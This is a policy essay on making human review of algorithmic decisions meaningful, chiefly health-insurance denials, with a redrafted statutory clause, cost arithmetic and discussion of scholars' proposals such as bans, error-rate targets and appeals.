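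Europe moved away from lawsuits in February 2025, when the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts, if anything, will settle whether a human fallback is real. But a rejected job applicant is not a party to the contract between the vendor and the employer.

### Three ways around a one-sentence rule

Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence law for health insurers: "A human must review each denial." Some real laws are not much longer. According to Khan, Washington State passed a law in 2026 that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit.

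An insurer receives 10,000 requests for treatment a month, and its software recommends denying 1,500 of them. The insurer could comply without any real review in at least three ways:

1. It could have an employee sign the denials in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, the average that reporters calculated for Cigna, all 1,500 would take 30 minutes.
2. It could hire a conscientious nurse, show her only the software's summary of each case, and require a supervisor's approval for every reversal. She would look at every denial, but would rarely have grounds to stop one and could never do so alone.
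3. It could stop issuing denials. The software could return a request as "incomplete", approve a cheaper treatment, or leave the request pending until the patient gives up. Telemarketers did something similar when they hung up after a short ring to keep calls out of the count.

### A redrafted clause

A stronger version might read:

1. An "adverse decision" is any response that gives a patient less than the treating clinician requested. A request that the insurer has not decided within seven days counts as approved.
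2. Before an adverse decision takes effect, a clinician qualified in that treatment must read the patient's record and the treating clinician's reasons. The reviewing clinician must record a decision before seeing any software recommendation.
3. The reviewing clinician may approve a request without anyone's permission, and the insurer must carry out the clinician's final decision. The insurer must not reward or penalize clinicians for speed or for how often they approve or deny.
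4. No clinician may decide more than six requests per hour of review, unless the regulator sets a different limit for that kind of treatment.
5. The regulator must supply test cases with known answers. The insurer must mix them into ordinary work and publish the results every quarter for each kind of treatment.
6. The insurer must record what the clinician opened and when, and give the patient that record on request. If it cannot, it must pay for the treatment and pay the patient $500.
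7. The insurer, and not the clinician, owes any damages under this section.

The requirement should oblige the insurer to carry out the clinician's decision, because a reviewer's corrections can otherwise go unused. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeals court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court still received the uncorrected draft.

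At ten minutes each, 1,500 reviews take 250 hours a month. If clinicians cost $150 an hour, that is $37,500, or $25 per denial, whereas batch signing costs about $75 in total. Spread over all 10,000 requests, real review adds $3.75 per request. If the insurer skipped the reviews and 75 patients asked for their records and collected $500 each, those payments would exceed its savings, even before it paid for their treatment.

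### What the redraft still misses

The second paragraph has a serious flaw. It hides the software's recommendation from the clinicians, but they can easily guess it, because the insurer has no reason to send them anything except requests the software recommends denying.

To prevent guessing, the insurer would have to mix in requests that the software would approve. If these made up half the requests a clinician reviewed, the work would double to 500 hours and $75,000 a month. If they made up a fifth, the work would rise by a quarter, but a clinician who always guessed "deny" would match the software four times out of five.

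The fourth and sixth paragraphs can ensure that a file is open for ten minutes, but the clinician might spend that time looking at a phone. The test cases should eventually reveal this, unless clinicians learn to recognize them, which they might do if the invented patients' medical records are unusually tidy.

The insurer can also choose its clinicians. The third paragraph forbids bonuses for denials, but a regulator would struggle to prove that the insurer had decided which clinicians' contracts to renew based on how often they approved requests. The seven-day limit could also hurt patients, since an insurer short of staff might approve treatments that do more harm than good.

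A bigger omission is the insurer's coverage policy, which the redraft doesn't change. If the policy excludes a useful test, a careful clinician will apply the policy correctly and refuse the test every time. The redraft also doesn't address requests that doctors have stopped making because they expect a refusal.

Finally, the review may not be worth doing. If only one in 1,000 of the software's denials were wrong, the clinicians could find at most one or two errors a month, and they might introduce more errors than they find.

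### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, because the human still looks like a safeguard, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt bad algorithms and to blame frontline staff for the results.

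Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if judges may never let it change a sentence, but if they sometimes may, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

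His second example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation but admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors, who chose to use such a system, were more responsible than the detective.

Green would replace these policies with two steps. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm, ideally with laypeople first and then with the officials concerned. Second, the plan would need approval from an elected body or through a public comment process. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

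He is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. He may be too pessimistic about reviewers, since child-protection workers in Allegheny County did well when the software was wrong, but his procedure would let a county present that kind of evidence.

A more serious objection is that written justifications can also become formalities. A vendor could supply a template, and a busy council could approve it without reading it. But the council has to pay attention only once per system, while the insurer's clinicians have to do so 1,500 times a month, so proper scrutiny before adoption takes much less effort. No council votes on a private insurer's software, so a licensing agency would have to fill that role.

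Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers who choose human review to regulate the whole system around the reviewer, though they take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. For police face recognition, they suggest a minimum accuracy for the software, tests of whether people can intervene successfully, training, and regular checks on performance. But they doubt that a reviewer would make the police more accountable, and warn that adding one could amount to "ethics washing". Their position on this example is fairly close to Green's.

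More recent writers also disagree about how much reviewers can do. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, criticizes US policymakers for treating human review as the default safeguard. Gaube and colleagues would divide the work into at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The second layer partly answers Green, because that person can find a bias that is invisible in any single case.

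Khan is more hopeful about legislation. The weakest bills let even a cursory review serve as an "escape clause", but others give workers a right to "reject, modify, and override" the software. The bills have also become more detailed over time. One California bill would give workers on critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also prohibited performance targets that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. That prohibition was arguably more useful, because the authority to override a model does little for workers who lose pay when they use it.

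### Where the comparison with telephone calls fails

Telephone calls are cheap, similar and easy to count, whereas decisions about jobs, loans and treatment vary widely. People hurt by errors in those decisions often don't know about the errors, so an AI law that relies on private lawsuits, as the TCPA does, must first require companies to tell people about the software.

Damages are also harder to set. A fixed $500 is reasonable for an unwanted call because most such calls do similar harm, but it would be far too little for a wrongly refused cancer drug and too much for a $30 blood test. The redraft therefore uses the fixed sum only for missing records and also makes the insurer pay for the treatment.

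Failures are also harder to measure in AI oversight than in autodialing. The FTC could count abandoned calls without deciding what a good sales call was. To count wrong denials, a regulator needs a second expert opinion on each case, and hiring decisions may have no right answer.

Friction has nearly the opposite effect in autodialing and AI oversight. Paying people to click protected the public a little by making each unwanted call slower and more expensive. But a slow review of a treatment request can leave a sick person waiting. If human review makes small loans too expensive to process, some people who would have repaid them won't get them.

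No law required clicker agents to judge calls, so the telephone record is better evidence about how companies behave than about how reviewers do. Telemarketers and insurers both choose their equipment, hire the person and count the results, and can save money by doing the least the rule's wording allows. The comparison therefore works best for routine, high-volume decisions, such as insurance claims for lab tests, and worst for decisions like criminal sentencing.

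### Doing without the reviewer

A legislature could simply ban the software. According to Khan, a 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms to deny health benefits. Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to measure anyone's attention, but human decisions don't get better, and a doctor could still secretly follow a forbidden score. A ban makes the most sense for uses that would be wrong even if the software were accurate, which is how Green sees predictive policing.

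Another option is to regulate results and let the company decide whether to employ reviewers. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Schwemer and Koivisto suggest error rates as one possible benchmark for human involvement. A regulator could have independent clinicians re-examine 400 randomly chosen denials. If they found 20 wrong, or 5 percent, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3 and 8 percent. At ten minutes per denial, reviewing the sample would take about 67 hours, compared with 250 hours for reviewing every denial.

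A company that met the target could use whatever mix of people and software worked best, so it would gain nothing by hiring a token human. But a good average doesn't help the patients in the remaining 5 percent, and the method works only when experts mostly agree on the right answer.

The last option is to accept full automation and give people a right to appeal to a human. The EU's Digital Services Act does roughly this for online platforms, which may remove posts automatically but must involve qualified staff when a user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto question whether a later review can repair harm already done.

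The main weakness of appeals is that few people make them, which is also why they are cheap. Suppose 150 of the insurer's 1,500 denials are wrong. Clinicians who caught 80 percent of the errors beforehand would prevent 120 wrong denials. If only 5 percent of the 150 patients appealed, and all of them won, appeals would help seven or eight.

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a legislature could require an insurer that loses an appeal to reopen every denial that rested on the same faulty rule. Suppose ten faulty rules each caused 15 of the 150 wrong denials. If each patient independently had a 5 percent chance of appealing, the chance of at least one appeal against a given rule would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent. On average, the insurer would correct about 80 wrong denials instead of seven or eight. If a faulty rule stayed in use for a second month, the chance of an appeal by then would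 rise to 79 percent.
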